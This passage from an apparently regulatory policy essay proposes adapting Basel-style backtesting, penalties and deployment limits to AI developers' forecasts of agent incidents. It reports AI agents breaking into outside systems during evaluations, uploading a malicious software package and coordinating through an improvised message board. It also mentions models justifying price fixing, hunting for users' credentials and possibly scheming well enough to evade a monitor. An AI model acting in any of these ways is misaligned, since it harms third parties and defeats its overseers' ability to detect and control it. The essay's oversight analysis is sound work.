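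A list of known incidents can't be used to test a claimed incident rate, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing happened. An outside body would need to draw its own sample from the developer's complete logs, and it would need to be independent of the developer. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

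### Systems that change during the test

Developers replace their models within months. Between January and July, four different models broke into real systems during seven of Anthropic's evaluation runs. By the time the company had assessed the incidents, it had two newer models that behaved quite differently in its replication, so a record of Mythos 5's behaviour would have been a poor guide to how either would behave.

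Frequent replacement of AI models weakens backtesting less than it might seem to, because a bank's portfolio also changes every day, and its record tests the bank's forecasting rather than one fixed portfolio. A developer could likewise issue a new forecast for each model. If it expects two unauthorised actions from one model, five from the next and three from a third, the regulator can compare the actual total with the forecast of ten. Precursor events also accumulate quickly enough to test many models separately before they are replaced.

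The bank record suggests when such forecasts would fail. Banks' VaR estimates were least accurate just after markets changed, because the models relied on data from calm periods. The release of a much more capable AI model is a comparable change, and forecasts based on its predecessors are likely to be worst in its first weeks of use. Anthropic says it later found more severe misalignment than its pre-release audits had led it to expect. A regulator that pooled forecasts across several models could therefore miss one serious error among many good predictions, so it should also test the forecasts for each new model separately.

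### Whether the penalty is large enough and early enough

Suppose a developer's true rate is 2 events per 10,000 runs. If it reports 2, the regulator expects ten events in 50,000 runs, and the yellow zone begins at fifteen. The developer then has an 8.3% chance of leaving the green zone by bad luck. If it reports 1, the yellow zone begins at nine, and that chance rises to 66.7%. Understating the rate therefore raises the chance of a penalty by about 58 percentage points, so to deter it, a fixed penalty must be at least 1.7 times what the developer gains from reporting the lower figure.

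That seems achievable, but not if the regulator penalised the developer only after a catastrophe. A developer that reported an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 when the truth was 1 in 100 would have a 1% chance of a penalty each year, so the penalty would need to exceed a hundred times its yearly gain from under-reporting. After a catastrophe, the developer might be unable to pay, just as a bank that has lost all its capital can't pay a penalty for exceeding its pledge.

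The timing of the test is harder to carry over. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. A rule that fixed the consequence in advance could have taken effect in those two weeks, but a quarterly count might have come too late.

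Some harm happens too fast for any penalty to stop it. The malicious software package that Mythos 5 uploaded was publicly available for roughly an hour, and 15 systems ran it. Only a safeguard that stops the agent immediately could help in such a case. The count could include attempts that the safeguard blocked, so that luck or a good filter doesn't hide a rising rate of attempts.

### From small failures to catastrophes

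The yearly risk of catastrophe by a given route is roughly the number of precursor events a year multiplied by the chance that each one becomes a catastrophe. If agents complete 10 million runs a year and take an unauthorised action in 1 of every 10,000, they take 1,000 such actions a year. To keep the yearly risk of catastrophe at or below 1 in 10,000, each action must have no more than a 1-in-10-million chance of becoming one.

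The traffic-light test checks only the number of actions. If a new model takes half as many but each is ten times as likely to end in catastrophe, the risk is five times as high even though the record looks better. This could easily happen as models become more capable. Similarly, the bank that sold insurance against a crash could report an accurate VaR while its worst possible loss grew enormously.

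Two papers suggest that ordinary behaviour may be a poor guide to extreme behaviour. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) measured a property of generated text and found that, for most outputs, higher values went with slightly lower probability under the model. But the model also gave high probability to some outputs with values far beyond any in its training data, which extending the ordinary trend would have missed. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that catastrophic tendencies may show up only in a few very specific situations, which makes them hard to sample.

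There is also evidence that mild failures can share causes with severe ones. Before the July break-ins, Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour. Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer to look for users' credentials. Anthropic considers the break-ins more severe instances of the same two problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. But Anthropic didn't learn from the earlier failures how bad the later ones would be, and the break-ins changed its view of how severe the consequences could get. The gap in severity between the break-ins and a catastrophe is much larger than the gap between the earlier failures and the break-ins.

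A count of zero is limited evidence even about frequent failures. OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in its five months, many of them from deliberate testing, and none at the highest level, which is for behaviour such as coherent scheming. By the usual 5% standard, zero events is compatible with an average of up to three every five months. The count would also be zero if a model schemed well enough to avoid the monitor.

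It is therefore best to treat a good record of predicting precursors as a necessary condition for trusting a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk. If a developer can't predict how often its agents break into other people's systems, a regulator has little reason to trust its estimate of something much rarer. That estimate needs separate support even if the developer predicts break-ins well.

### Sorting the features of the Basel test

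| Basel feature | Carries over? | Form for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Preset schedule of penalties | Directly | The regulator publishes the consequence of each count in advance |
| Burden of proof on the bank | Directly | The developer must show that a bad count doesn't reflect a fault |
| Documented exceedances | Directly | The developer explains every event, and the event stays in the count |
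| Daily trading losses | With changes | Precursor events per run, in settings that the regulator specifies |
| Independent exceedances | With changes | A count of separate causes, with the number of agents each affected |
| Rolling 12-month count | With changes | A new forecast and a new count for each model |
| Missing results counted as exceedances | With changes | A limit on the share of runs without a complete log |
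| Leniency after a market upheaval | No | A developer chooses when to introduce a more capable model |
| Counts that test the capital figure's own model | No | No record is long enough to test a yearly chance of catastrophe |
| Capital that absorbs the loss | No | Limits that make the harm less likely or smaller |

The features that carry over directly are mainly procedural rules for who decides, who must explain a bad count and what happens next. These rules would have been useful in 2026. The burden of proof matters especially because a developer knows more about its system than the regulator does. If the regulator had to prove that a bad count reflected a fault, the developer could win by withholding information.

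The Basel Committee's four classes of explanation could also help, as long as events stay on the record even when there is a convenient explanation. Anthropic initially blamed the break-ins mainly on a misconfigured environment, which was a real cause but not the only one.

### What could replace the capital multiplier

Holding capital can't contain an AI agent, so a regulator could instead require a safety margin, meaning a gap between the risk a developer estimates and the most the regulator will accept. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for one. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, later improvements in those abilities, and safeguards that people get around. They find that developers' frameworks often omit the margin.

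The margin could vary with the developer's record, as the Basel multiplier does. Suppose the regulator accepts at most 4 unauthorised actions per 10,000 runs and multiplies each developer's claimed rate by 3 before comparing it with that limit. A claim of 1.2 becomes 3.6 and passes. If the developer's count falls in the yellow zone and the multiplier rises to 3.4, the same claim becomes 4.08 and fails.

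Copying the Basel factors exactly would also copy their main weakness, which is that they multiply the rate the developer itself claims. A developer that claimed 0.6 events per 10,000 runs would pass even at the maximum factor of 4, however many events it had. The regulator could fix this by multiplying the observed rate instead once a developer leaves the green zone. Fifteen events in 50,000 runs are 3 per 10,000, which a factor of 3 raises to 9, whatever rate the developer claimed.

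A developer that fails could face limits on deployment. The regulator might let a new model complete 50,000 runs without internet access, then 500,000 with restricted access, and allow general use only if both counts were green. A developer whose true rate is double its claim has a one-in-three chance of passing the smaller stage but almost no chance of passing the larger one. Unlike capital requirements, these limits reduce opportunities for serious harm while there is still little evidence. They also delay useful products, and 6.8% of developers that exactly meet their claims would fail the first stage by bad luck. The regulator should therefore respond to a failed count by collecting a larger sample before it imposes a long delay.

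The limits would have to cover use inside the company. Maheshwari and colleagues note that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins also happened during testing, so limits that applied only from public release would not have covered them.

Banks can give up their own models and use the standardised approach. AI regulation has no equivalent formula for catastrophic risk, but a regulator could apply the tightest deployment limits to any developer that doesn't report or whose reports repeatedly fail. A threat to reject a developer's figures would then be believable, whereas supervisors' threats to withdraw a bank's model often weren't.

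None of this estimates the risk of catastrophe itself. *Dark Speculation* proposes that people other than the developer make that estimate. One group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and insurance underwriters would separately estimate their probability and cost. Insurers lose money if they price a risk too low, so they have a reason for caution that developers lack. But that reason weakens when a loss would be large enough to bankrupt the insurer, and the regulator then faces the same problem it had with a bank that bets everything on one trade.
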